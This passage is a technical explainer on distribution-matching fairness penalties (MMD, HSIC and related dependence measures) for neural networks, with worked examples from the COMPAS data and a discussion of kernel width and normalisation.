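# Distribution-matching penalties for fairness in neural networks: MMD, HSIC and related dependence measures

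## Group fairness criteria and penalised training

Distribution-matching penalties are terms added to a neural network's training objective to push it to treat groups of people alike. Ordinary training rewards a network only for predicting well. The penalty grows as the predictions come to depend on a sensitive attribute, such as sex, race or age, on which they should not depend. The best-known penalties of this kind are maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). Both come from statistics, where MMD is used to test whether two samples have the same distribution and HSIC is used to test whether two variables are related.

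People who use these penalties assume that a low penalty in training means the predictions hardly depend on the attribute, that the groups will therefore have similar error rates, and that this similarity will hold for people outside the training data. Each of these assumptions can fail, and understanding how requires knowing the error rates, the fairness criteria that compare them, and how a penalty enters training.

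### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A binary classifier takes a person's features, X, and outputs a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means the classifier rates the person as more likely to belong to the positive class, such as people who repay a loan. The decision, Ŷ, is 1 if the score is above a threshold and 0 if it is below. Y is the true label, and S is the sensitive attribute, which has two values in most of this literature.

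COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, works the same way on a scale of 1 to 10. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the news organisation ProPublica matched two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, with later arrests and treated every score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. Its counts for two groups give all the rates needed here.

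| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, rated higher risk (true positives) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, rated low risk (false negatives) | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, rated higher risk (false positives) | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, rated low risk (true negatives) | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate: share who reoffended | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Positive rate: share rated higher risk | 58.8% | 34.8% |
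| True positive rate: share of reoffenders rated higher risk | 72.0% | 52.3% |
| False positive rate: share of non-reoffenders rated higher risk | 44.8% | 23.5% |

The base rates in this table are too high. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) traced the excess to a mistake in how the reporters assembled the data, and put the two-year reoffending rate for the whole dataset at 36.2% instead of 45.1%. The mistake has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, because they are calculated separately for non-reoffenders and reoffenders.

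### Three criteria and their gaps

Demographic parity requires the decision to be independent of the sensitive attribute, Ŷ ⊥ S. With two groups that comes down to equal positive rates, so the natural measure of failure is the difference between them:

demographic parity gap = | P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1) |

For COMPAS, the demographic parity gap is 24 percentage points. Demographic parity ignores the true label, and Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) criticised it for this in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* for two reasons. First, a lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as it accepted the same percentage of each group. Second, when base rates differ between groups, even a perfectly accurate classifier violates it.

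Their alternative, equalised odds, requires the prediction to be independent of the sensitive attribute among people with the same true label, Ŷ ⊥ S | Y. Groups must have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. A perfect classifier always meets this requirement. Equal opportunity requires only one of these equalities, usually equal true positive rates (Ŷ ⊥ S | Y = 1). In the COMPAS table, the true positive rates differ by 20 percentage points and the false positive rates by 21.

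Hardt and his co-authors had in mind cases where Y = 1 is the outcome people want, such as repaying a loan, so that equal opportunity protects those who deserve a favourable decision. In COMPAS, Y = 1 means reoffending, so the people who deserve a favourable decision are those who do not reoffend, and the rate that affects them is the false positive rate. A reader who sees "equal opportunity" reported on a dataset like this should check which class it was computed for.

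Demographic parity and equalised odds generally conflict when base rates differ. A group's positive rate is its base rate times its true positive rate, plus the remaining share times its false positive rate, so groups with the same true and false positive rates but different base rates generally have different positive rates. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) sets out this identity in full.

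The abbreviations are inconsistent across papers. "EO" means equal opportunity in *fairret* (Buyl, Defrance and De Bie, 2023), a software library of fairness penalties, but equalised odds in *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (Mao, Deng and colleagues, 2023). "EOD" means the equalised odds difference in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026), but the equal opportunity difference in *FairBalance* (2021).

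Equalised odds also involves two gaps, and authors boil them down to one number in different ways. Kenfack and colleagues report the larger, which for COMPAS would be 21 points. Adding the two would give 41 for the same decisions. Mao and colleagues do both, minimising a sum in training and reporting the larger gap afterwards. (Their training formula, as printed, also divides each group's false positives by the size of the whole group instead of by its true negatives and false positives together. With unequal base rates that quantity stays above zero even when the false positive rates agree.)

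A third convention keeps the signs. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), a large survey, writes equalised odds as the sum of the signed differences in true and false positive rates, and Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, take half that sum. These differences can cancel: if one group's true positive rate is 20 points higher and its false positive rate 20 points lower, the sum is zero, even though the classifier is far more accurate for that group and violates equalised odds. A gap of "10 points" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the convention, and figures from two papers may not be comparable.

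### Why training needs a stand-in for the gap

Gradient-based training cannot minimise the gap directly. It adjusts the network's weights in many small steps, each following the gradient, which is the rate at which the quantity to be minimised changes as each weight changes. A tiny change in the weights moves every score a little, but it changes a decision only when somebody's score crosses the threshold. In the COMPAS table, one more white reoffender crossing the threshold would shift the true positive rate for white defendants by 1/966, about a tenth of a percentage point. Until someone crosses, the gap does not change. Its gradient is therefore zero nearly everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so it gives the training algorithm no direction to follow.

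The usual solution is to replace the yes-or-no decision with a smooth surrogate function. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) and *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) both start from this substitution. One option is to pass the score through a steep S-shaped curve that approximates the threshold, but a closer approximation is flatter away from the threshold, which weakens the gradient there. Another is to use the raw score and penalise the difference between the groups' average scores.

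However, two groups can have the same average score but very different rates of positive decisions. Suppose every man scores 0.54, while 40% of women score 0.9 and the other 60% score 0.3. Both averages are 0.54, so the penalty is zero. With a threshold of 0.5, every man gets a positive decision but only 40% of women do, a demographic parity gap of 60 percentage points.

Matching whole distributions instead of averages ensures that, if the scores of men and women have the same distribution, the same share of each group lies above any threshold. Likewise, Hardt and colleagues point out that a score that is independent of the attribute given the true label yields decisions that satisfy equalised odds at every threshold. Exact independence of the scores is thus a stronger condition than the criteria require, but it is practical because a smooth penalty can measure it.

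### The penalised objective

Whatever the penalty, it enters training in the same form. The network's weights, θ, are chosen to minimise

prediction loss(θ) + λ × penalty(θ)

The prediction loss is normally cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives a low score to a positive example or a high score to a negative one. At each step, the training program computes scores for a batch of examples. It calculates the loss from the scores and true labels, and the penalty from the scores and sensitive attributes. A label-conditioned penalty also uses the true labels. The program then adds the loss and penalty and adjusts the weights to lower the total.

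The penalty weight, λ, controls the trade-off between predictive accuracy and fairness. When λ is zero, the penalty has no effect on training. As λ grows, training trades away more accuracy for each reduction in the penalty. Buyl and colleagues show that if the penalty is zero exactly when the fairness criterion holds, an infinite λ turns the preference into a hard constraint. Any finite λ gives a compromise, and the objective does not specify how large a fairness gap will remain.

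The same λ can also have different effects under different penalties, because their natural sizes differ. In *FFB*, a benchmark of fairness methods, Han, Chi and colleagues (2024) tried weights from 50 to 1,000 for HSIC but from 0.2 to 4 for the penalty on the difference in average scores. Comparing methods at equal λ would therefore be meaningless, but one can compare the accuracy each keeps at a given gap, over a range of weights.

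Penalty methods are regularly compared with adversarial debiasing and post-processing. Adversarial debiasing, as described in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018), trains a second network to predict the sensitive attribute from the main network's output, and trains the main network to make that prediction fail. Post-processing leaves the trained network unchanged and picks a separate threshold for each group, sometimes with randomisation, so that the chosen rates match across groups.

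Adversarial training also has a weight that trades accuracy for fairness. Kenfack and colleagues used an adversary to train a model that makes predictions from tabular data, and tested it on 120 tasks built from US census surveys. Raising the weight from 0.7 to 25 cut the average equalised-odds gap from 9.8 to 7.2 points but lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 68.8%.

### Who has to know the attribute, and when

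A penalty that compares groups can only be computed if the training data include each person's group. After training, the network can make decisions from X alone. Mao and colleagues count this as an advantage over post-processing, which needs each new person's group to apply the right threshold. Measuring the gap on new people still requires knowing their groups.

Leaving the attribute out of the data does not replace the penalty, because other features carry information about it. In a small artificial example from Zhang and colleagues, a random bit, r, marks the group, and an input, u, tends to be higher when r is 1. An ordinary logistic regression that received both inputs based its prediction on 0.7u + 0.7r. Removing r would still have left information about the group in u. When trained for demographic parity, the model instead learned 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6, which uses r to subtract the group's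 contribution from u. That correction requires r at prediction time. A network that receives only X has to reach independence by changing how it uses u, which can reduce accuracy more.

### The datasets

Six datasets recur in the experiments. The last two columns of the table give the average gaps over ten runs, in percentage points, that Han and colleagues measured after ordinary training with no penalty.

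| Dataset | Contents and usual task | Attribute for the gaps shown | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 people from a 1994 US census survey; income above $50,000 | Sex | 16.7 | 7.9 |
| COMPAS | Defendants in Broward County, 2013–14; new offence within two years | Race | 16.8 | 20.1 |
| ACS Income | 1.66 million people in the 2018 American Community Survey; income above $50,000 | Sex | 9.1 | 1.8 |
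| CelebA | 202,599 photographs of celebrities with 40 labels each; here, whether the label is "attractive" | Sex | 52.4 | 35.5 |
| UTKFace | 23,705 photographs of faces aged 0 to 116; age group | Sex | 25.7 | 17.2 |
| Waterbirds | Bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds; waterbird or landbird | Background, in place of a human attribute | – | – |

Interpreting later results requires knowing how large the gaps are without a penalty. On ACS Income, for instance, an ordinary network already has nearly equal true positive rates for men and women, so a penalty can barely improve equal opportunity and could make results worse.

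Adult is the most heavily used of the six datasets, but its $50,000 income cut-off is a problem. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) found that this cut-off sat at the 76th percentile of American incomes in 1994, but at the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. Few people in those groups earn more than the cut-off, and a standard model is more accurate on them than on the population as a whole (92.7% for women against 85% overall), whereas the usual worry is that it will be less accurate. When Ding and colleagues moved the cut-off, the size of the fairness gaps and the accuracy lost by closing them changed substantially. They built ACS Income as a replacement, with far more people and a choice of cut-offs.

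CelebA has a similar shortage in one subgroup. Many experiments predict blond hair with sex as the sensitive attribute, and only about 1% of the images show blond men. The test set that Mao and colleagues used has 180 blond men among 19,962 images, so misclassifying one of them changes the true positive rate for men by more than half a percentage point.

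## How MMD and HSIC measure dependence on a sensitive attribute

MMD compares two groups by mapping each score to a long list of features, averaging the features within each group, and measuring the distance between the two averages. HSIC measures how the same features vary with the attribute across the whole batch, so it also works when the attribute is a number such as age.

### Kernels as lists of features

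In the earlier example, men and women had the same average score but a 60-point gap in positive decisions. Comparing averages detects the difference if each person is described by two features, the score *a* and its square *a*², because the average square is 0.29 for men and 0.38 for women. Distributions that agree on both averages may still differ in the average cube or a higher power, so a longer list of features can detect more differences.

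A kernel allows a very long list without writing it out. Distances between average features depend only on inner products, which multiply the matching entries of two lists and add up the results. A kernel, k(a, b), is a formula that gives the inner product directly from the two scores. For the list (a, a²), it is ab + a²b². Most fairness penalties use the Gaussian kernel:

k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)² / 2σ²)

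The Gaussian kernel equals 1 when two scores are the same and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on the width, σ. Expanding the exponential as a power series gives the kernel's infinite list of features, exp(−a²/2σ²) × (a/σ)ʳ / √(r!) for a score a and r = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The kernel therefore compares every power of the score at once.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Let μ₀ and μ₁ be the average feature lists of the two groups. MMD is the length of the difference between them. Squaring that length and multiplying out leaves only inner products, which the kernel supplies:

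MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are the scores of two people drawn independently from one group, and b and b′ come from the other. The formula adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between groups. With m scores from one group and n from the other, the estimate from a batch is

(1/m²) Σ k(aᵢ, aⱼ) + (1/n²) Σ k(bᵢ, bⱼ) − (2/mn) Σ k(aᵢ, bⱼ)

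*A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) defines MMD as the largest difference between the two groups' averages that any function in a limited class of smooth functions can produce. The kernel defines this class, and the "maximum" in MMD is taken over it.

Suppose two men both score 0.55, and two women score 0.35 and 0.75. Both groups average 0.55, but with a threshold of 0.5, both men and only one woman get a positive decision. For a Gaussian kernel with σ = 0.2, two scores 0.2 apart have a kernel value of exp(−0.5) = 0.6065, and two scores 0.4 apart have a value of exp(−2) = 0.1353.

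| | Man, 0.55 | Man, 0.55 | Woman, 0.35 | Woman, 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 0.55 | 1 | 1 | 0.6065 | 0.6065 |
| Man, 0.55 | 1 | 1 | 0.6065 | 0.6065 |
| Woman, 0.35 | 0.6065 | 0.6065 | 1 | 0.1353 |
| Woman, 0.75 | 0.6065 | 0.6065 | 0.1353 | 1 |

The average of the men's block is 1, the average of the women's block is (1 + 1 + 0.1353 + 0.1353)/4 = 0.5677, and the average of the between-group block is 0.6065. So MMD² = 1 + 0.5677 − 2 × 0.6065 = 0.355. The same kernel gives 0.78 for the earlier example with the 60-point gap. A penalty on average scores would be zero in both cases.

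Raising the lower woman's score or lowering the higher woman's score reduces MMD² at a rate of 2.36 per unit of score. The gradient with respect to the men's scores is zero, because any small move away from 0.55 brings a man's score closer to one woman's score and further from the other's. Training on the penalty alone would therefore move both women's scores towards 0.55.

The women's block includes each woman's similarity to herself, which is always 1 and inflates the estimate. Gretton and his co-authors also give an unbiased version that omits these self-comparisons and divides by m(m − 1) and n(n − 1) instead. This version can be negative, and for these four people it is 1 + 0.1353 − 1.2131 = −0.078, which shows that two people per group are too few for a reliable estimate of the population value.

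### Why a characteristic kernel misses no difference

A kernel with few features can give an MMD of zero for groups that the classifier treats very differently. Suppose half the men score 0.3 and half score 0.7, while three-quarters of the women score 0.5, one-eighth score 0.1 and one-eighth score 0.9. Both groups have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.04, so the MMD is zero for a kernel whose features are the score and its square. With a threshold of 0.6, however, 50% of men and 12.5% of women get a positive decision.

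Gretton and colleagues prove that MMD with a Gaussian kernel is zero only if the two groups have the same distribution. If MMD is zero, the groups have the same average for every feature, and so for every weighted sum of features. With a Gaussian kernel, such sums can come within any tolerance, ε, of any continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1. The two groups' averages of that continuous function can then differ by at most 2ε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the averages must be equal. Two distributions that give every continuous function the same average are identical.

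Kernels with this property are called characteristic. The Laplace kernel, exp(−|a − b|/σ), is another example. The result applies when the MMD between whole populations is exactly zero. It does not show how different the groups can be when MMD is small.

### The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion

HSIC applies one kernel to the scores and another, l(s, s′), to the sensitive attribute, which gives each person two lists of features. The cross-covariance is a table with a row for each score feature, a column for each attribute feature, and the covariance of the two in each cell. HSIC is the sum of the squared entries in this table. If both kernels are characteristic, HSIC is zero only when score and attribute are independent.

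Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005), in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms*, introduced the measure. As with MMD, the features disappear from the formula and only kernel values remain:

HSIC = E[k(a, a′) l(s, s′)] + E[k(a, a′)] E[l(s, s′)] − 2E[k(a, a′) l(s, s″)]

The pairs (a, s) and (a′, s′) belong to two people, and s″ is the attribute of a third. HSIC is also the squared MMD between the actual joint distribution of score and attribute and the distribution produced by randomly shuffling the attribute among people.

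For a batch of n people, let K be the n × n matrix of score similarities and L the matrix of attribute similarities. The standard estimate is

(1/n²) tr(K H L H), where H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ

The centring matrix, H, subtracts the mean of each row and column, just as covariance subtracts the mean of each variable. The trace, tr, sums the diagonal of the product, which here is the same as multiplying K and HLH entry by entry and summing. Some authors divide by (n − 1)² instead of n², which changes the value by less than 1% for a batch of 256. *Supervised Feature Selection via Dependence Estimation* (Song, Smola and colleagues, 2007) derives an unbiased version that sets the diagonals of both matrices to zero.

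For the four people above, let s be 0 for men and 1 for women, with l(s, s′) = ss′. Subtracting the mean of ½ turns the attribute into (−½, −½, ½, ½), so the entries of HLH are ¼ for same-sex pairs and −¼ for opposite-sex pairs. The entries of K sum to 4 in the men's block, 2.2707 in the women's block and 4.8522 over the eight entries between the sexes. The trace is therefore ¼ × (4 + 2.2707 − 4.8522) = 0.355, and dividing by n² = 16 gives an HSIC of 0.022.

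### The two measures agree when the attribute is binary

The trace in this calculation equals the MMD² found earlier, which is no coincidence. Let p be the share of people with s = 1. The average feature list of the whole population is pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀, and the covariance between the score features and s is

pμ₁ − p × (pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

HSIC is the squared length of this list, so

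HSIC = p²(1 − p)² × MMD²

When p = ½, the factor is 1/16. *Global sensitivity analysis for optimization with variable selection* (2018), which is outside the fairness literature, gives the same relationship as p² times the squared MMD between one group and the whole population.

Using a different kernel on a binary attribute only multiplies HSIC by a constant, l(0,0) + l(1,1) − 2l(0,1). This constant is 1 for the coding above, 2 for a kernel that is 1 when two people share a group and 0 otherwise, and 4 if the groups are coded as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. Two programs that both add "HSIC" to the loss with the same penalty weight can therefore differ fourfold in the strength of the penalty.

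The factor p²(1 − p)² has a larger effect, because it shrinks quickly as one group becomes rare.

| Share of the smaller group | p²(1 − p)² | Compared with equal groups |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0625 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.0256 | 0.41 |
| 10% | 0.0081 | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.000098 | 0.0016 |

For a fixed difference between two groups' score distributions, the HSIC penalty is about eight times smaller when one group makes up 10% of the data than when the groups are equal in size, and more than 600 times smaller when it makes up 1%. With a binary attribute, a larger penalty weight compensates exactly for this reduction. The reduction probably helps to explain why the FFB benchmark used weights of up to 1,000 for HSIC. Song and colleagues removed the effect of group size by coding the attribute as 1 divided by the group's size for one group and −1 divided by the group's size for the other. HSIC is then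 proportional to MMD² whatever the groups' shares of the data.

A larger penalty weight does not solve the problem when there are three or more groups. *Information Constraints on Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Lopez, Regier and colleagues, 2018) shows that HSIC for a categorical attribute is a weighted sum of the squared MMDs between pairs of groups, with weights that depend on the groups' shares of the data. In a formula from *FAIRSPLIT* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026), each group contributes the squared distance between its average and the overall average, multiplied by the square of its share. If three groups make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the data, a given distance counts 36 times as much for the largest group as for the smallest. The penalty weight multiplies every group's contribution by the same amount, so the network can still lower the total while leaving the smallest group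 almost as far from the rest as before.

### What linear kernels leave out

HSIC detects every kind of dependence only with suitable kernels. With the linear kernels k(a, a′) = aa′ and l(s, s′) = ss′, each person has one score feature and one attribute feature, so the cross-covariance table has a single cell and HSIC is the squared covariance between score and attribute. For a binary attribute, this equals p²(1 − p)² times the squared difference in average scores between the two groups, which is zero for the four people above.

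Recent papers still use HSIC with a linear kernel. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) reports experiments with this kernel, which reduces HSIC to a squared cross-covariance. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) includes linear-kernel HSIC as a baseline and warns that it controls only linear dependence. Readers therefore need to know which kernels a paper uses to tell what kind of dependence its HSIC penalty controls.

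A linear kernel on the predictions weakens the guarantee, even if the attribute has a Gaussian kernel. Li, Perez-Suay and colleagues (2019), in *Kernel Dependence Regularizers and Gaussian Processes with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness*, call the result fairness in expectation, meaning that the average prediction is the same whatever the attribute, but the spread may differ. Their example is an income model that predicts the same average for men and women but a larger variance for one sex. The top 10% of predicted earners could then all be of that sex, so the penalty would not prevent unequal selection by an employer or lender who picks from the top of the list.

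### Continuous attributes and several attributes at once

MMD compares groups, so using it with age requires cutting age into bands, and the penalty then does not measure differences within a band. HSIC requires only a similarity between any two values of the attribute, which a Gaussian kernel provides for age.

Suppose three people aged 20, 40 and 60 score 0.3, 0.7 and 0.3. The covariance between age and score is zero because the score rises and then falls by the same amount. With Gaussian kernels of width 0.2 for the score and 20 years for age, the centred kernel matrix for the scores is 0.192 times the matrix with rows (1, −2, 1), (−2, 4, −2) and (1, −2, 1). Multiplying it entry by entry by the kernel matrix for age and summing gives 0.273, and dividing by n² = 9 gives an HSIC of 0.030. The penalty can therefore detect a disadvantage that affects the young and the old but not the middle-aged.

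Lopez and colleagues compare the two approaches on photographs of 38 faces under different lighting. The network should recognise the person whatever the direction of the light. An earlier method divided the directions into five groups and matched the groups with MMD, whereas HSIC could use the direction itself, as three coordinates.

The same formula can handle several attributes at once, because the kernel can take a list of attributes as its input. A linear kernel on columns for sex and race adds up the dependence on each column, so it misses the case where a model favours white men and Black women over white women and Black men but the averages by sex and by race are equal. A Gaussian kernel on the whole list detects this pattern because it compares people on both attributes together.

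An experiment by Song and colleagues illustrates the difference, although it is about selecting input features. They generated data with 22 features, in which the class depended only on the combination of two of them and neither was informative alone. A selection procedure that used HSIC found the pair, even with small samples, when it started from all the features and discarded the least useful, but it failed when it scored the features one at a time.

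### Kernel width

The width of a Gaussian kernel determines which differences between distributions affect the penalty most. When σ is much larger than any distance between scores, the kernel is close to 1 − (a − b)²/2σ². Substituting this into the formula for MMD² cancels the variances of both groups and leaves (difference in average scores)²/σ². A very wide Gaussian kernel therefore gives almost the same penalty as a linear one. It remains characteristic in theory, but differences other than those in the averages contribute very little.

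When σ is very small, nearly all pairs have a similarity close to 0, and moving a score slightly does not change that, so the penalty is large but its gradient is close to 0. The next table shows both extremes of σ. The two men still score 0.55 in both columns. In one column both women score 0.75, so the averages differ. In the other they score 0.35 and 0.75, as before.

| Width σ | MMD², women at 0.75 and 0.75 | MMD², women at 0.35 and 0.75 | Slope of the kernel at a distance of 0.2 |
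|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.0 | 1.5 | about 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.35 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.00007 | 0.05 |

The difference in averages gives a penalty about twice as large as the difference in spread at σ = 0.2, and 134 times as large at σ = 2. A larger penalty weight could offset the small values in the last row, but it would not change that ratio. For any given σ, the slope is steepest between scores exactly σ apart. At σ = 0.02, the slope in this example is so close to zero that training on the penalty would not change anyone's score.

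A common rule, which Gretton and colleagues use in their 2012 paper, sets σ to the median distance between points in the two samples combined. They describe it as a compromise between very small and very large σ and note that the best choice is an open question. They also write that the estimate falls to zero at both extremes, which is true of the unbiased version. If all scores are different, the three-term version with self-comparisons instead approaches 1/m + 1/n as σ shrinks, so a constant, non-zero penalty during training may mean the kernel is too narrow.

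Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, tested the effect of kernel width on the Adult dataset. They trained a small network with an MMD penalty on the scores of people with a negative true label, using a range of widths at three penalty weights (0.1, 1 and 5). They then measured accuracy and the gap in false positive rates between men and women. Accuracy fell slightly as the width decreased from 10 to 0.1, and sharply below 0.1. The gap was smallest at intermediate widths, and the best compromise between accuracy and the gap was at widths between 0.1 and 0.5.

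Their kernel is exp(−(a − b)²/l²), without the usual 2 in the denominator, so this range corresponds to σ between about 0.07 and 0.35. Song and colleagues write exp(−σ(a − b)²), where a larger σ means a narrower kernel, so it helps to check the formula before copying a value. Prost and colleagues found that the best widths were close to the standard deviation of the scores and suggested this as a general rule. Their evidence is weak because it comes from one dataset and one small network, but the rule agrees with the calculation above, in which the slope is steepest at a distance of one width.

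Accuracy drops sharply when the kernel width is below 0.1, even though a narrow kernel gives almost no gradient for pairs of people whose scores are far apart. In a batch of 256, many people have nearly the same score, and these pairs still have a strong gradient. Prost and colleagues suggest that a narrow kernel makes MMD respond to any small difference between the distributions. The network would then lose accuracy by matching details that have little effect on the gap.

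The kernel's shape seems to matter less. Gaussian and Laplace kernels gave similar results in their experiments. Shkabrii and colleagues, who applied an HSIC penalty to a hidden layer, likewise report that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy was stable across several smooth kernels and a range of widths.

### Scores, logits or a hidden layer

A penalty can act on any quantity the network computes on the way to a decision, such as the logits or the scores. The sigmoid function is strictly increasing, so two groups have identical score distributions exactly when they have identical logit distributions. A penalty of zero therefore means the same thing for logits and scores, but in practice the penalty stays above zero, and then the two versions differ.

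Scores of 0.50 and 0.54 are as far apart as scores of 0.95 and 0.99, but the logits of the first pair differ by 0.16 and those of the second by 1.65. A penalty on logits therefore gives far more weight to differences among people the network is already confident about, most of whom are far from a threshold of 0.5. A penalty on scores hardly moves confident predictions, because its gradient passes through the sigmoid, whose slope is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 but only 0.01 at 0.99. That is reasonable if the threshold is near 0.5, but less so if the decision depends on who scores above 0.95.

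Scores also have a fixed range, so a given kernel width always covers the same fraction of it. Logits are unbounded, and their spread tends to grow as a network becomes more confident. A width of 0.1 that suits scores could be far too narrow for logits. Recomputing the width from the median distance in each batch avoids this problem.

The fixed range does not remove all sensitivity to scale. If the two women's scores in the example moved from 0.35 and 0.75 to 0.45 and 0.65, MMD² at σ = 0.2 would fall from 0.355 to 0.038, even though every decision at a threshold of 0.5 would stay the same.

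Penalising dependence in a hidden layer is stricter than penalising it in the scores. If the hidden features are independent of the attribute, so is everything that later layers compute from them, including the output of a new classifier trained on the same features for another purpose. Independent scores do not imply independent hidden features. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) lists MMD as a penalty on hidden features and HSIC as a penalty on predictions, but each measure can be applied to either. Prost and colleagues apply MMD to scores, and Shkabrii and colleagues apply HSIC to a hidden layer.

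FairSplit, a method by Shkabrii and colleagues, learns a mask that divides the network's hidden features into two sets. The classifier uses only one set, and a penalty lowers the HSIC between that set and the sensitive attribute. The training objective also encourages a high HSIC between the other set and the attribute, so that the other set can hold the information about the attribute. Because distances grow with the number of features, FairSplit divides the squared distance in the Gaussian kernel by that number.

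Requiring the features, and not only the predictions, to be independent of the sensitive attribute can destroy useful information, as an artificial example from Li and colleagues shows. The outcome is positive if the attribute and another quantity, u, have the same sign, and negative otherwise. The outcome is independent of the attribute, so a model could predict it well and still satisfy demographic parity, but it would need both u and the attribute because neither alone reveals the outcome's sign. Removing all information about the attribute from the features leaves only u, so the model can no longer predict the sign. A penalty on the predictions permits the accurate model. The example assumes that the model may use the sensitive attribute as an input, which anti-discrimination law may forbid.

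### From statistical tests to fairness penalties

Both measures come from statistics. In 2007, Song and colleagues used HSIC to select the input features that depend most strongly on the label. A fairness penalty instead minimises dependence on the sensitive attribute. The Variational Fair Autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each input into a short list of hidden features, uses MMD for this purpose. Its penalty makes the distribution of those features similar across groups, such as the five groups into which it divided lighting directions. Lopez and colleagues prove that this penalty is a special case of HSIC.

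Pérez-Suay, Laparra and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Kernel Learning*, added HSIC to regression models, where it has a convenient property. With a squared-error loss and a linear kernel on the predictions, the whole objective is quadratic in the model's weights, so a formula gives the best weights without any gradient descent. For linear regression with centred inputs X, centred sensitive attributes S and targets y, it is

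w = (XᵀX + αI + (λ/n²) XᵀSSᵀX)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here α sets the strength of the usual penalty on large weights, and λ sets the strength of the fairness penalty. The matrix XᵀS contains, up to a factor of n, the covariance of every input with every sensitive attribute. Raising λ shrinks the weights of inputs that vary with a sensitive attribute and has little effect on the others. The formula gives the weights directly, so trying many values of λ takes little computation. A neural network has no such formula, because its predictions are not linear in its weights.

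A second version of their method replaces the linear model with a nonlinear one and puts a kernel on the sensitive attributes. In an artificial test, it matched the HSIC of an ordinary kernel regression that left out the sensitive variable, with about 30% less prediction error. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* points out that the kernel on the predictions is still linear. The closed-form solution depends on this linear kernel, but the kernel also limits the method to fairness in expectation.

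In 2019, Li and colleagues extended this work by showing that adding the penalty is equivalent to changing the prior of a Gaussian process, a model that treats the unknown function as random. This equivalence makes it possible to learn settings such as kernel widths from the data, but it also revealed that tuning the width of the kernel on the attribute to minimise the whole objective can lower the penalty without making the predictions any fairer. This can happen because HSIC depends on that width but the prediction loss does not. In the example of the three people aged 20, 40 and 60, increasing the width for age from 20 years to 200 cuts HSIC by a factor of nearly 5,000, although the scores stay the same.

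They address this by normalising. The normalised cross-covariance operator (NOCCO), from earlier work in statistics, divides the covariance between two sets of features by the variation within each set, much as a correlation divides a covariance by two standard deviations. The penalty is tr(R_a R_s), where R_a = HKH(HKH + nεI)⁻¹, R_s is the same expression with L in place of K, and ε is a small constant for numerical stability. Minimising a loss with this penalty has no closed-form solution, but neural networks don't need one, and Shkabrii and colleagues use this form. However, each batch requires inverting matrices as well as computing them.

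To keep a closed form, Li and colleagues also normalised by the attribute's features only. The penalty is then the variance in the predictions that the attribute can explain. If the attribute's kernel is flexible enough, this variance does not depend on the kernel's width. For a binary attribute, where p is one group's share of the data, the penalty is p(1 − p) times the squared difference between the groups' average predictions, whereas ordinary HSIC multiplies that square by p²(1 − p)². If one group makes up 10% of the data, a given difference therefore counts 36% as much as it would if the groups were equal in size, compared with 13% under ordinary HSIC.

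## Other dependence measures used as penalties

Researchers have used many measures besides MMD and HSIC as fairness penalties. These measures differ in the kinds of dependence they detect and in how reliably they can be estimated from a batch. To test them, suppose again that people are aged 20, 40 or 60, as in the earlier HSIC example, with a third at each age. Everyone aged 40 scores 0.7 and everyone else scores 0.3, so a plot of score against age is an upside-down U.

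| Measure | Compared | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | Score and age | 0 |
| HSIC (widths 0.2 and 20 years) | Score and age | 0.030 |
| Mutual information | Score and age | 0.64 |
| Maximal correlation (HGR) | Score and age | 1 |
| Exponential Rényi mutual information (ERMI) | Score and age | 1 |
| Distance covariance, squared | Score and age in years | 0.79 |
| Energy distance | Scores at 40 and at other ages | 0.8 |
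| Wasserstein distance | Scores at 40 and at other ages | 0.4 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz divergence (width 0.2) | Scores at 40 and at other ages | 4.0 |

Only Pearson correlation misses the pattern. The other values are on different scales, so their relative sizes mean nothing.

### Pearson correlation

Pearson correlation is the covariance of two variables divided by the product of their standard deviations. It lies between −1 and 1, and a penalty uses its square or absolute value. Estimating it from any batch takes very little computation.

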